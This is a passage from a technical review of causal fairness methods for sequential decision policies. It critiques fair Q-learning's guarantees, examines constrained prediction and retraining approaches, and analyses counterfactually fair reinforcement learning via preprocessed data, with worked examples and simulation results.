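This formula contains no probability of the current action. In the example, treatment adds 1 whatever the value of M, so the averaged blip is 1 and the policy treats everyone. Plain averaging gives the same difference, 6 − 5 = 1. Nabi and colleagues describe this step as analogous to removing M and G from the Q-functions, which suggests that they intended to leave the current action out of the weights for the Q-functions too.

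## What the fair Q-learning guarantee proves, and how the method performed

The case for fair Q-learning depends on Theorem 2 of Nabi and colleagues. It concerns the distribution p̃ in which the constrained models p*(G | X) and p*(M | G, X) replace p(G | X) and p(M | G, X), while the models of the decisions and outcomes are unrestricted. According to the theorem, if the constrained models satisfy PSE_Y = 0 and PSE_{A_k} = 0 at every stage, both effects are also zero under p̃. Because the decision models are unrestricted, Nabi and colleagues also conclude that the constraints will hold "under any policy for A we pick", so the search for the best policy needs no further fairness check. We went through the proof and do not think it supports this wider conclusion. The constraint can fail once the policy changes. It can also fail under the logged policy if the analyst imposes it through the weighted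 estimates.

### The proof

For the outcome, the argument has five steps. The argument for the actions has the same structure.

1. M precedes all actions and outcomes, so it is enough to consider X, G, M, A and Y without separating the stages.
2. By the mediation formula, the forbidden effect under p̃ is Σ_{x,m} (Ẽ[Y | g, m, x] − Ẽ[Y | g′, m, x]) p*(m | g′, x) p(x), where Ẽ is the mean under p̃.
3. Replace Ẽ[Y | g, m, x] with E[Y | g, m, x], the corresponding mean in the records.
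4. Rewrite the sum as a weighted average of Y over p̃. The weights are the w_n of the weighted estimator, with p* in place of p.
5. This average is zero because the analyst chose p* to make it zero.

Step 3 requires the policy to stay unchanged. Step 5 treats an average over the records as an average over p̃.

### A new policy changes the forbidden effect

The mean that step 3 carries over from the records depends on what the logged policy did:

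E[Y | g, m, x] = Σ_a p(a | g, m, x) E[Y | a, g, m, x]

We constructed an example in which this matters. The mean of Y is G(2M − 1) + AG, and the logged policy treats a random half of all cases. The mean outcome is then 0 in group 0 and 2M − 0.5 in group 1. If p denotes P*(M = 1 | G = 0), the direct effect of G is 2p − 0.5. This is zero at p = 0.25, which therefore satisfies the constraint.

Treatment helps group 1 and makes no difference to group 0, so fair Q-learning, which averages over G and M, recommends treating everyone. This raises the mean outcome in group 1 to 2M and makes the forbidden effect 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the agency treated nobody, the effect would be −0.5.

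The theorem's conclusion about p̃ can thus hold after step 3 only if "unrestricted" means that the analyst leaves the logged decisions as they are. If the analyst may insert any policy, the conclusion is false. The effect stays the same in some special cases, such as a one-stage problem in which treatment helps both groups equally at given values of M and X and neither the old nor the new policy responds directly to G. But an agency that suspects its own screeners of racial bias cannot assume that the old policy did not respond directly to G.

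The constraint on actions holds in a one-stage problem for a simpler reason. If the rule uses neither G nor M, G cannot affect the action. With several stages, even this constraint can fail, because later decisions use earlier results. Suppose staff record a problem more readily when they visit families in group 1. If a new second-stage rule relies heavily on that record, race will affect the second decision, even if the old rule ignored the record.

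The analyst can fix this by imposing the constraint again under the new policy. In our example this requires 2p = 0, so in the new fair world M is never 1 in group 0. Treating everyone is still the best policy there, so the procedure stops after one repetition. In general, the new constraint may change the best policy, which changes the forbidden effect again. Alternatively, the analyst could impose a much stronger requirement, that the effect average zero for every action at every value of X, which would cover all one-stage policies that use only X. In our example this would require p = 0.5 for the untreated and p = 0 for the treated, and no model of M can satisfy both.

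The closest published argument comes from work on prediction. *Fair Multiple Decision Making Through Soft Interventions* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) considers systems in which several decision models feed into one another, and points out that building each model separately cannot guarantee fairness because upstream models pass discrimination to downstream ones.

### A zero estimate without a zero effect

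For step 5 an even smaller example is enough. Let the mean of Y be 1 + G, where a fair coin decides G, and leave out X and M. With q for P*(G = 1), the weighted estimate of the effect is

0.5 × 2/q − 0.5 × 1/(1 − q)

At the true value q = 0.5, this gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct. Setting q = 2/3 gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the constraint appears to hold. But the mean outcome is still 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, so the effect in the analyst's fitted distribution is still 1.

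Adding 9 to every outcome changes no causal effect, but it moves the point where the estimate is zero to q = 11/21, or about 0.52. A larger constant would bring q even closer to one half. An analyst could therefore satisfy the constraint while giving up almost nothing, by moving the zero point of the outcome scale.

The same thing seems to have happened in a published experiment. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi and colleagues simulate 5,000 cases in which the direct effect of G on Y is 2 − 2X + M(1 + X), with X standard normal. The average effect is 2.19. They constrain it to lie between −0.05 and 0.05 using four estimators, and for the weighted one, which involves only the models of G and M, they report a direct effect of 0.05. No model of M could bring the average effect that low. The most favourable one sets M = 1 exactly when X is below −1, and by our calculation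 this still leaves an average effect of 1.92. The reported 0.05 must be the value of the weighted estimate, not the effect in the fitted distribution.

### Putting the constraint on the outcome model

To avoid this problem, the analyst can compute the effect by inserting the fitted models into the mediation formula. In the coin example no value of q then satisfies the constraint, and the model of the outcome has to change instead. The reparameterisation in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* does this. For one mediator and a binary attribute, let

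f(x, g, m) = E[Y | x, g, m] − E[Y | X = 0, G = g, M = 0]

and write the regression as

E[Y | x, g, m] = f(x, g, m) − Σ_{x′,m′} f(x′, g, m′) p(m′ | G = 0, x′) p(x′) + w₀ + w₁g

If we hold g fixed and average over the covariates and over group 0's mediators, the first two terms cancel, leaving w₀ + w₁g, so w₁ is the direct effect. In the coin example f is zero, so with w₁ = 0 the fitted regression predicts 1.5 for everyone. The theorem also covers effects along several paths at once, if the direct path is one of them.

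Nabi and colleagues add a second device, a hybrid likelihood. Normally each record counts equally when one averages over X. In the hybrid version the analyst chooses the records' weights along with the other parameters . They compared the methods on the same simulated data, with a fifth of the outcomes missing:

| Method | Direct effect in the fitted model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 0.999 |
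| Original constrained likelihood | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Reparameterised likelihood | 0.00 | 3.377 |
| Hybrid likelihood | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Hybrid and reparameterised | 0.00 | 1.569 |

The hybrid predictors look nearly as accurate as the unconstrained one. A later result suggests that they are too accurate to be fair.

In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser solve the constrained problem exactly. They apply a general theory from *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024), which uses a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating the constraint. As this price varies, the best predictor traces a path, and the solution is the point on the path where the effect is zero. Let ψ be the unconstrained prediction, Θ the forbidden effect under ψ, and D the weight w_n of the weighted estimator, computed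 from the true distribution. For squared error, the best fair prediction is

ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − Θ D(z)/E[D²]

and the constraint raises the mean squared error by Θ²/E[D²]. In the coin example D is 2 in group 1 and −2 in group 0, so E[D²] = 4. The prediction for group 1 falls from 2 to 1.5, the one for group 0 rises from 1 to 1.5, and the error grows by 0.25. For binary outcomes and a logarithmic loss, the analyst instead solves a quadratic equation for each case at a given price, then searches for the price that makes the effect zero.

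The correction is largest where D is large, which is the case for rare kinds of cases. If group 1 made up 90% of the population in the coin example, everyone would receive the prediction 1.9, a change of 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that the solution is statistically optimal but affects some groups more than others, and they suggest examining which groups are most affected. They also raise the possibility of constraints that hold at each value of the covariates.

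We can check the hybrid predictors with the formula for the price of fairness. For the simulation above, we calculate E[D²] at about 5.17, so removing an effect of 2.19 from the real population must raise the mean squared error by at least 2.19²/5.17, or 0.93. The hybrid methods raised it by only 0.17 and 0.57, so their predictions leave a direct effect of at least 1.3 and 0.5 respectively in the population from which new cases come. This is probably because the direct effect is negative for people with high X. Giving those people more weight moves the average toward zero with little change to anyone's prediction, but new cases are not weighted this way.

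Nabi and Benkeser also prove conditions under which an estimated predictor satisfies the constraint in large samples. The analyst needs good estimates of D and E[D²], and a consistent estimate of the forbidden effect under the outcome model being used, even if that model is wrong. The ordinary weighted estimator instead estimates the effect in the data. When the outcome model is wrong, these two effects differ, and the correction removes the wrong amount. In simulations with up to 1,600 cases, Nabi and Benkeser left an interaction out of the outcome model. An estimator that inserts the fitted models into the mediation formula still brought the effect to zero, as did a weighted estimator that averages predictions instead of outcomes, but the ordinary weighted estimator did not. These results qualify the advantage that Nabi and Shpitser saw in needing no outcome model.

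For prediction, these methods can close the gap in step 5, provided that the analyst measures the effect on the final predictor and in the real population. They do not close the gap in step 3. In our first example, the reparameterised regression with w₁ = 0 is 2G(M − p), and treating everyone adds 0.5G, so the forbidden effect is again 0.5. Policies also present a problem that predictions do not. An analyst can make predictions fair by changing the regression, but the agency does not control what follows a visit, so a policy that is optimal under a corrected outcome model is optimal for outcomes that the real families will not have.

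### Constraints on the policy in use

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, measure path-specific effects under the decision model that is about to go into use. Their example is a bank whose loans alter its customers' credit scores and therefore its own later decisions. They proceed as follows:

1. Train a decision model on the records, with penalties for unfair effects.
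2. Simulate the population that would result if the bank used this model.
3. Recompute the unfair effects in the simulated population and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

Repeated retraining, which our first example called for, converges if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. Hu and Zhang require ε < β/γ, where ε is the population's sensitivity, β is the smoothness of the loss and γ is its curvature, but this ratio appears to be upside down. One round of retraining can multiply the distance between two models by εβ/γ, so the safe condition is ε < γ/β, which is stricter. Hu and Zhang say their criterion may be hard to meet in practice, and in their experiments the procedure converged when the sensitivity was reasonably small.

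The test used 5,000 simulated loan applicants over five rounds, with each model making the loan decisions. With ordinary logistic regression, the effect of group membership on loan approval through earlier decisions grew from 0.058 to 0.340. A model constrained to demographic parity did worse, ending at 0.481, while the retrained model ended at 0.002. The retrained model was less accurate in the last round, at 0.692 compared with 0.917 for logistic regression. These results assume that the bank knows exactly how its decisions change its customers' finances.

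Work from 2025 and 2026 also constrains the policy itself, although none of it appears to extend the reparameterised or closed-form solutions to policies. *FairITR* (2026) maximises the value of a treatment rule while limiting the gap between groups in who receives which treatment. The limit applies to the rule itself, so the gap cannot reappear when the rule replaces the old one, but the criterion does not separate permissible from forbidden paths. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) adds a measure of fairness in outcomes, and *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) includes a long-run gap between groups in the optimisation. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) is the most similar mathematically. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise a primary outcome while limiting an adverse event. It computes the best policy for each of many penalties on the adverse event,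 estimates the value and the constraint for each policy, and selects among them.

The same approach could work for a forbidden effect. Take a one-stage policy that treats cases with covariates x with probability π(x), and let Δ_a(x) be the average direct effect of G on Y when everyone at x receives action a. The forbidden effect under the policy is

Σ_x p(x) [Δ_0(x) + π(x)(Δ_1(x) − Δ_0(x))]

This is linear in π. If τ(x) is the benefit of treatment, the best policy treats whenever τ(x) exceeds λ(Δ_1(x) − Δ_0(x)), with λ chosen to make the total zero and ties broken at random. If no policy can make the total zero, we can tell from the same calculation. Suppose that in our first example a quarter of group 0 has M = 1. Then the only policies that satisfy the constraint treat a random half of the cases. This withholds a useful treatment from half of group 1 without benefiting group 0, which shows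 that causal fairness constraints can cause harm without helping anyone.

### Results on simulated data

Nabi and colleagues tested fair Q-learning on a simulated problem with two decisions, using 5,000 cases and 100 bootstrap samples. The average outcome was 4.82 under the logged policy, 7.219 under unconstrained Q-learning and 6.104 under the fair version. The fair version therefore achieved about 54% of unconstrained Q-learning's gain over the logged policy. They also ran value search on this problem, with linear scoring rules whose coefficients ranged from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.5.

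For a simpler problem with a single decision, they compared all three methods. The logged policy had a value of 0.24, and we have added the share of the gain that each fair version kept:

| Method | Unconstrained | Fair | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.414 | 1.189 | 81% |
| Value search | 1.134 | 1.056 | 91% |
| G-estimation | 1.375 | 1.312 | 94% |

Q-learning performs best without the fairness constraint, but fair g-estimation outperforms fair Q-learning by 0.12. Both fair methods choose among rules that use only X, so both could have chosen the same best rule. One would expect this pattern if the code weighted the Q-functions by the probability of the current action, as the printed formula does. This is because g-estimation has no such factor and the simulated logged policy depended strongly on M and G. A badly fitting regression could also explain the pattern.

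Before the constraint, the estimated forbidden effects in the one-stage problem were 1.618 on the outcome and an odds ratio of 0.685 on the action. Nabi and colleagues restricted the estimates to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and between 0.95 and 1.05. They did not measure the effects again under the learned policies. For the outcome we can do so from the equation that generated the data, in which G appears as G(1 − 3X₂ + M + A). X₂ averages zero, so under any rule that uses only X the forbidden effect is

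1 + P(M = 1 | G = 0) + the share of cases treated

This is at least 1, ten times the permitted maximum, in the real population and in any fair world that keeps the distribution of X. The reported fair policies therefore gave up some performance to meet a constraint that they did not satisfy.

Rare mediator values also make the weights in this simulation unstable. When X₁ = X₂ = X₃ = 1, which is not unusual, M is 0 in 12% of group 0 but only 0.03% of group 1. Any group 1 record with these covariates and M = 0 has its weight multiplied by about 355.

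An earlier version of the paper, with 1,000 cases, reported much smaller losses. In the one-stage problem, Q-learning fell from 5.69 to 5.63, value search from 5.72 to 5.53 and g-estimation from 5.26 to 5.24, compared with 3.48 under the logged policy. Two-stage Q-learning fell from 7.41 to 7.34. In that version, the analyst constrained the models of Y and M but not the model of G, so the fair rules could use G. The best fair rule from value search had a coefficient of 0.5 on G, which is a direct effect of the sensitive attribute on the decision. The later version removed G from the rules. The two versions used different data, so it is unclear how much of the larger loss is due to this change.

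### The COMPAS study

The study on real data used records, published by the news organisation ProPublica, of defendants scored by COMPAS, a risk score that US courts consult when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Nabi and colleagues kept the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants. G was race, X was age and gender, and M was prior convictions. They treated a score of 7 or more, which 28.9% of defendants had, as a decision to detain.

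The data contain no reward, so they invented one. It has a parameter θ for how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone:

| Decision | What happens | Approximate average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | Anything | −1.5 |
| Release | Defendant reoffends | −1.5θ |
| Release | Defendant does not reoffend | 1.5 |

For a defendant who will reoffend with probability r, release has the expected utility 1.5(1 − r) − 1.5θr. This exceeds −1.5 when r(1 + θ) < 2, so the best policy releases everyone with

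r < 2/(1 + θ)

The threshold is 1 at θ = 1, 0.67 at θ = 2, 0.5 at θ = 3 and 0.4 at θ = 4. (The actual utilities are absolute values of normally distributed numbers, which raises the threshold at θ = 2 to 0.68.) The high threshold at low θ explains why both the fair and the unconstrained policy detain nobody there.

Between θ = 2 and θ = 3, the threshold passes through the middle range of risks, and the policies begin to detain people. Around θ = 2.6, the fair and unconstrained policies had nearly the same utility, even where they detained different numbers of people. A wrong decision about one defendant lowers utility by 1.5(1 + θ) times the distance between the defendant's risk r and the threshold. At θ = 2.6, wrongly releasing someone with a risk of 0.60 lowers utility by only 0.24. Two policies can therefore disagree about many borderline defendants and still have similar average utility.

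When θ was about 3 or higher, the policies detained at least as many people as the COMPAS scores would, and their utilities differed widely. Nabi and colleagues had reduced every variable to two values, so the unconstrained policy can distinguish 16 kinds of defendant. The fair policy doesn't use race or prior convictions, so it can distinguish only four. For example, in a group of the same age and gender, half the members might have a risk of 0.3 and half a risk of 0.7. At θ = 2, the fair policy releases them all, for an average utility of −0.75. The unconstrained policy releases only the lower-risk half and gets −0.675, a difference of 0.075. At θ = 3, the fair policy gets −1.5 whatever it does and the unconstrained policy gets −0.9, a difference of 0.6.

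The study illustrates how much depends on the choice of utility, as Nabi and colleagues intended, but it is weak evidence about fairness. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, so the measure may reflect where the police patrol and whom they stop. The way utility is defined also makes the forbidden effect on it depend on the policy. Detention has the same average utility for everyone, so race can affect utility only among released defendants. A policy that detains everyone therefore has a forbidden effect of zero, and releasing more people can bring the effect back. The learned policies detain more people as θ rises, so constraining the effect at the logged detention rate of 28.9% does not determine its size at other rates.

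## Counterfactually fair policies learned from preprocessed data

Fair Q-learning limits an average effect that changes with the policy, so its guarantee can fail once a new policy replaces the logged one. Wang and colleagues instead restrict the policy's inputs. Their algorithm rewrites the stored data so that a person's entries no longer depend on the person's group, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns from the rewritten data. A policy that uses only such data makes fair decisions whatever it has learned. Fairness here means counterfactual fairness extended from a single decision to a long sequence, and it covers the decisions but not their results.

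### The definition over many steps

Consider a program that asks patients for a pain score every week and then decides whether a counsellor should call. Wang and colleagues model such a program as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Each group has its own process:

X_0 = f_0(G, U_0)

X_t = f(G, X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, U_t)

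R_t = f_R(G, X_t, A_t, U^R_t)

The equations stay the same from week to week. G never changes, and nothing in the model affects it. The hiring example would not fit this model, because there gender is a confounder that influences both the sensitive attribute (prior convictions) and job offers.

Let h_t be a patient's history up to week t: the group, the states so far, and the earlier actions and rewards. From h_t one infers the patient's noise terms. Let A_t(g′) be the action the policy would choose if the patient had belonged to group g′, with the same noise and the same earlier actions. The policy is counterfactually fair if, for every history, every week, every action a and every alternative group g′,

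P(A_t(g′) = a) = P(A_t(g) = a)

where g is the patient's real group.

The earlier actions stay at their recorded values even if they were discriminatory. Suppose that last week the old rule denied a call to a patient in group 1 but would have called the same patient in group 0. The definition compares this patient with a group 0 counterpart who also went without the call. One reason for fixing the actions is that the analyst then needs only a model of the patients, whereas working out what the old rule would have done also requires a model of that rule and its random element. Another is that the program cannot undo its past actions and can only make its later decisions fair.

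A stricter definition would let the earlier actions change along with the group. This week's decision would then have to be the same as if the patient had received the call. If a call lowers pain by one point, the rule would have to ignore the extra point of pain that the denial caused, which could hurt the patient the definition is meant to protect. But the stricter definition also stops old discrimination from influencing new decisions. The two definitions differ only when a fair rule takes over from an unfair one partway through. A fair rule that had made every decision since the first week would have given the patient the same actions in either group, with any random draws held fixed.

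### Why the full set of counterfactual states is enough

Write X_t(g) for the state a patient would have in week t as a member of group g, again with the same noise and earlier actions. One of these values is the recorded state, and the others are counterfactual. With two groups, the augmented state is

X̃_t = (X_t(0), X_t(1))

Theorem 1 states that a policy is counterfactually fair if it uses only augmented states as input. This holds because changing a patient's group changes which of the two numbers we observe but not the numbers themselves, so the policy receives the same input and chooses each action with the same probability. The order of the numbers must not depend on which one was recorded. If the recorded state always came first, a patient in group 1 might have the state (5, 7) and the counterpart in group 0 the state (7, 5), which would reveal the group.

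This theorem avoids the main problem with the guarantee for fair Q-learning, because it holds for every policy that takes augmented states as input, including a badly trained one. Augmented states also keep information that fair Q-learning would average out, such as whether a patient has more pain than others in the same group.

Theorem 2 concerns the search for the best policy. A fair policy could in principle use all the augmented states since the first week, and the number of such policies grows enormously with time. The theorem shows that the best one is stationary, meaning that it uses only the current augmented state and applies the same rule every week. This follows because each entry of the next augmented state depends only on the corresponding entry now, the action and new noise:

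X_{t+1}(g) = f(g, X_t(g), A_t, U_{t+1})

The augmented states therefore form their own Markov decision process. By standard theory, such a process has a stationary optimal policy, and unmodified fitted Q iteration can be used to search for it. The noise terms alone would also be a fair input, but the policy would need every one from the first week onward. The augmented state combines their effects into one number per group.

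The process also needs a reward that does not depend on the patient's group. Wang and colleagues average the counterfactual rewards, weighted by the size of each group:

R̃_t = Σ_g P(G = g) R_t(g)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *PyCFRL*, which describes a software library for the method, that this step improves the policy's reward but is not necessary for fairness. To see how it helps, suppose everyone has the same augmented state and the groups are of equal size. A call raises the reward from 4 to 5 in group 0 and from 0 to 1 in group 1, but the logged policy called 10% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. The average recorded reward is 1.4 with a call and 3.6 without, so calls look harmful. The averaged counterfactual rewards are 3 with a call and 2 without, which gives the correct benefit of 1. G became a confounder because it was left out of the policy's input, and the new reward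 removes this confounding.

### The preprocessing algorithm

Nobody observes the counterfactual states, so the algorithm has to estimate them. It assumes additive noise: each state is the average for people with the same group, previous state and previous action, plus a noise term that would be the same in either group. The steps are:

1. Estimate the average first state in each group, and the share of people in each group.
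2. Fit a regression μ(x, a, g) that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group, and a similar one for the reward.
3. For each person's first state, subtract the average of the person's own group and add the average of group g. This gives the estimate of X_0(g).
4. For each later state, subtract the prediction for the person's real group and add the prediction for group g, starting from the estimate of X_{t−1}(g). Do the same for the rewards.
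5. Assemble the augmented states and averaged rewards, and run fitted Q iteration on them.

In symbols, for a person in group g_i with recorded state x_t, step 4 is

estimate of X_t(g) = x_t − μ(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, g_i) + μ(estimate of X_{t−1}(g), a_{t−1}, g)

The formula on the *Preprocessor* page of PyCFRL's documentation has the first state where x_t should be. This looks like a misprint, and anyone writing their own code from that page should correct it.

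Suppose the mean pain score in the first week is 6 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. A patient in group 1 reports 5, one point above the group's mean. The same patient would have reported 7 in group 0, so the augmented state is (7, 5). A patient in group 0 who reports 7 is also one point above the mean and would have reported 5 in group 1, which gives the same augmented state. Any policy that takes augmented states as input must treat the two patients alike. Suppose both receive a call.

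Suppose the expected score in the following week is 0.5x + 3 − a in group 0 and 0.5x + 2 − a in group 1, where x is this week's score and a is 1 after a call. The patient in group 1 has an expected score of 0.5 × 5 + 2 − 1 = 3.5 but reports 4, so the noise is 0.5. To find the counterfactual score, the algorithm must start from the 7 that the patient would have reported in the first week as a member of group 0. That gives 0.5 × 7 + 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 6, and the new augmented state is (6, 4).

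A simpler correction would change the group only in the latest step and start from the recorded 5. The counterfactual score would then be 0.5 × 5 + 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 5, which is too low, because it leaves out the effect that group membership had on the first score. For the patient in group 0, with the same noise, the results are:

| | Patient in group 1 | Patient in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 5 | 7 |
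| First augmented state | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |
| Second report | 4 | 6 |
| Second augmented state, sequential correction | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Second augmented state, latest step only | (5, 4) | (6, 5) |

With the simpler correction, a rule that calls patients whose first entry is at least 5.5 would call the patient in group 0 and not the other. Simulations confirm that the sequence matters. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied, at every step, two corrections designed for single decisions, in an environment with additive noise. The resulting policies were fairer than uncorrected ones but still noticeably unfair.

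### What additive noise assumes

Additive noise is a strong assumption. It implies that a patient's score in one group determines exactly what it would have been in the other. As in Silva's argument about standardised scores, the data contain only one of the two scores for each patient, so we cannot learn from them how closely the two are related. If the score in group 1 were the group's mean plus twice the noise, a patient in group 1 who reports 6 would have a noise of 1 and a counterfactual score of 7, but the algorithm would calculate 8. Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace additivity with a weaker assumption, but they still need the noise to determine both scores.

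Additive noise also rules out states with only two values. Wang and colleagues need the history to determine the noise exactly. In the hotline example, an earlier report on file showed only that a family's noise was below 0.6, so the family's counterfactual file was uncertain.

Even if the model is right, the method removes every difference that group membership causes. Suppose the scores of 6 and 4 reflect real pain, so that patients in group 0 suffer more because of their work. The algorithm will still treat a patient in group 1 who reports a pain of 5 like a patient in group 0 who reports a pain of 7. This is sensible if patients in group 1 under-report their pain, but not if the difference is real, and we cannot tell which is true from the data on reported pain. Under this definition, the analyst cannot declare the path through real pain permissible.

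Because the noise is independent of G, both groups have the same distribution of augmented states under a fair policy. They therefore receive each action equally often, so in this model counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues' (2026) extension of the method had the smallest difference in action rates between groups in two simulated environments, among policies that did not act at random.

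### A fair rule has to know the group

The finished policy does not take G as an input, but the preprocessing that prepares its input does. If two patients both report a pain level of 5 in the first week, the one in group 1 has the augmented state (7, 5) and the one in group 0 has (5, 3). A program that calls everyone whose first entry is at least 6 will call the first patient and not the second, although they differ only in their group.

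Such a rule discriminates by the older standard of direct effects. If the comparison holds the reported pain score equal, the counterfactually fair rule fails the court's test that Pearl turned into a formula. An organisation that is not allowed to record race, or to use it in individual decisions, cannot apply the rule.

Patients may also withhold or misreport their group. If a patient in group 0 who reports 7 claimed to belong to group 1, the program would calculate the state (9, 7) and might offer more help. The method has no safeguard against this.

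The program also needs counterfactual values from earlier weeks, which were never observed. For example, it needs the first week's counterfactual score of 7 to calculate the second augmented state of the patient in group 1. PyCFRL keeps these values in a buffer and warns users that the buffer works correctly only if each call passes the next step of the same trajectories. A program could instead store each patient's complete record and recalculate the values every week. Without either the buffer or the complete record, it cannot calculate a correct augmented state, as when a patient transfers from another clinic without records.

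### The regret bound

With estimated counterfactual states, the policy is only approximately fair and approximately optimal. Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues bounds its regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best policy that reads the true augmented states. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated counterfactual states and rewards, n the number of transitions in the data, and J the number of rounds of fitted Q iteration. Leaving out constants, the bound is the sum of three terms:

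ε/(1−γ)³ + log n/((1−γ)³√n) + γ^J/(1−γ)²

The first term comes from learning on wrong counterfactual states and rewards. The second is the sampling error of the regressions in fitted Q iteration, which shrinks with more data. The third arises because the algorithm starts from an arbitrary Q-function and stops after J rounds. This third term has the same form as the bound that Ernst and colleagues cite.

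The factor (1−γ)⁻³ is 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and a million at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10 in total. If we set the constants to 1, an error ε of 0.01 already makes the first term 10. By our calculation, the second term falls below 10 only with about 2.1 million transitions and below 1 only with about 390 million, while the simulations use thousands. The bound shows that regret disappears as the estimates improve, but a hospital could not use it to predict how much reward it will lose.

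It also depends on several assumptions besides additive noise:

- Linear features: the Q-function is a weighted sum of d known features of the augmented state and action, and remains one after every round of the recursion.
- Coverage: the logged data vary enough in every direction of the feature space. A number λ₀ measures the variation in the direction where it is smallest.
- Independence: the n transitions are independent draws. Consecutive weeks of one patient's record are not.
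- Bounded error: the same ε applies to every week.

In the bound as printed in Zhang and colleagues (2026), the sampling term contains the factor d/λ₀. If one feature marks a counsellor's call and the old program made such calls in 1% of weeks, then λ₀ is at most 0.01, and the term is at least a hundred times larger than it would be at λ₀ = 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for programs that rarely used an expensive option, even though access to such options is the most likely to be disputed.

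The bounded-error assumption is doubtful because each counterfactual state builds on the previous one. Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that errors might accumulate over time. Suppose every week adds an error of e, and a fraction ρ of the previous week's error carries over. The total never exceeds 2e if ρ = 0.5, as in the pain example, and approaches 10e if ρ = 0.9. If ρ = 1.1, it reaches about 57e after 20 weeks and keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues' version of the regret bound has separate terms for errors that arise when the policy is in use.

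### The unfairness bound

Theorem 4 bounds the expected distance between the policy's decisions for a person and for the same person in another group. Each decision is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for every other, so the distance is √2 if the decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Apart from constants and a small probability that the estimates fail badly, the bound is

ξ^α + ε^α, where ξ = ε/(1−γ)² + log n/((1−γ)²√n) + γ^J/(1−γ)

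ξ bounds the error in the learned Q-function, which has the same three sources as the regret. The second term, ε^α, reflects errors in the counterfactual states that the deployed policy takes as input. These errors can make a person's estimated augmented state differ slightly from the one they would have had in another group.

A slight difference changes the decision only if two actions have nearly the same value. The margin condition limits how often this happens. It requires that the share of cases in which the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by less than s be at most a constant times s^α. Halving the error halves this bound if α = 1, but if α = 0.5, the error has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve it. If a large share of patients gain exactly nothing from a counsellor's call, no positive α satisfies the condition, and the theorem does not apply.

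The bound would be too pessimistic if the counterfactual states used to make decisions were exact. Theorem 1 would then guarantee perfect fairness however poor the Q-function was, but the bound would still contain ξ^α, which is positive in any finite data set. To improve fairness in practice, an analyst should probably improve the model of the patients before working on the Q-function.

### Experiments on synthetic data

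Wang and colleagues measure unfairness by discordance. They run a policy on simulated people, with each person's noise and earlier actions held fixed, and count how often the chosen action would have been different in another group:

discordance = the largest value, over all pairs of groups g and g′, of the share of decisions with A_t(g) ≠ A_t(g′)

A value of 0 means perfect fairness, and 1 means that every decision changes. A policy that decides by coin toss scores 0 if the toss comes out the same in both groups. Separate tosses would give 0.5, although the policy would be just as fair.

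In their simulations, γ was 0.9 and the logged policy depended on G. They used neural networks for the Q-functions, so the linear-feature assumption behind the bounds did not hold. PyCFRL's *Empirical Results* repeats one of the designs with minor changes and gives the equations. With δ for the strength of the group's influence, they are

X_0 = −0.3 + δG + U_0

X_t = −0.3 + δ(G − 0.5) + 0.5X_{t−1} + 0.4(A_{t−1} − 0.5) + 0.3X_{t−1}(A_{t−1} − 0.5) + 0.3δX_{t−1}(G − 0.5) + 0.4δ(G − 0.5)(A_{t−1} − 0.5) + U_t

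R_t = −0.3 + 0.3X_t + 0.5δG + 0.5A_t + 0.2δX_tG + 0.7X_tA_t − δGA_t + U^R_t

All noise is standard normal. The experiment compares the preprocessing method with random actions, a policy that uses everything including G, and an "unaware" policy that uses everything except G. The training data cover 100 to 2,000 people over 10 steps, and δ ranges from 0 to 2. Each setting has 50 repetitions, and the evaluation uses 10,000 new simulated people.

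Discordance under the preprocessing method fell as the sample grew. The documentation reports that it was lower than under the full and unaware policies at every setting, but this cannot be quite right at δ = 0, where the states do not depend on G and the unaware policy therefore has zero discordance. The preprocessing method had a lower reward than both policies.

The example in *PyCFRL* gives figures for the trade-off. The data covered 500 simulated people over 10 steps, with logged actions chosen at random:

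| Policy | Value | Discordance |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −1.444 | 0 |
| Reads everything, including G | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Reads everything except G | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Preprocessed data | 7.358 | 0.042 |

The preprocessing method removed about 90% of the full policy's discordance and kept 88% of that policy's gain over random actions. The library calculated discordance in a simulator fitted to the same data, as an analyst with real records would have to do. If the model behind the simulator is wrong, the measured discordance can be wrong too. The fairness check of Kusner and colleagues has the same weakness.

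Leaving out G made the policy slightly less fair. We can see how this happens by working out the first decision in the design above, with δ = 1, groups of equal size and only the immediate reward counted. Acting then changes the reward by 0.5 + 0.7X − G:

| The best rule that reads | Decisions that would change with the group | Average gain over never acting |
|---|---|---|
| X and G | 17% | 0.361 |
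| X only | 37% | 0.295 |
| Both counterfactual states | 0% | 0.355 |

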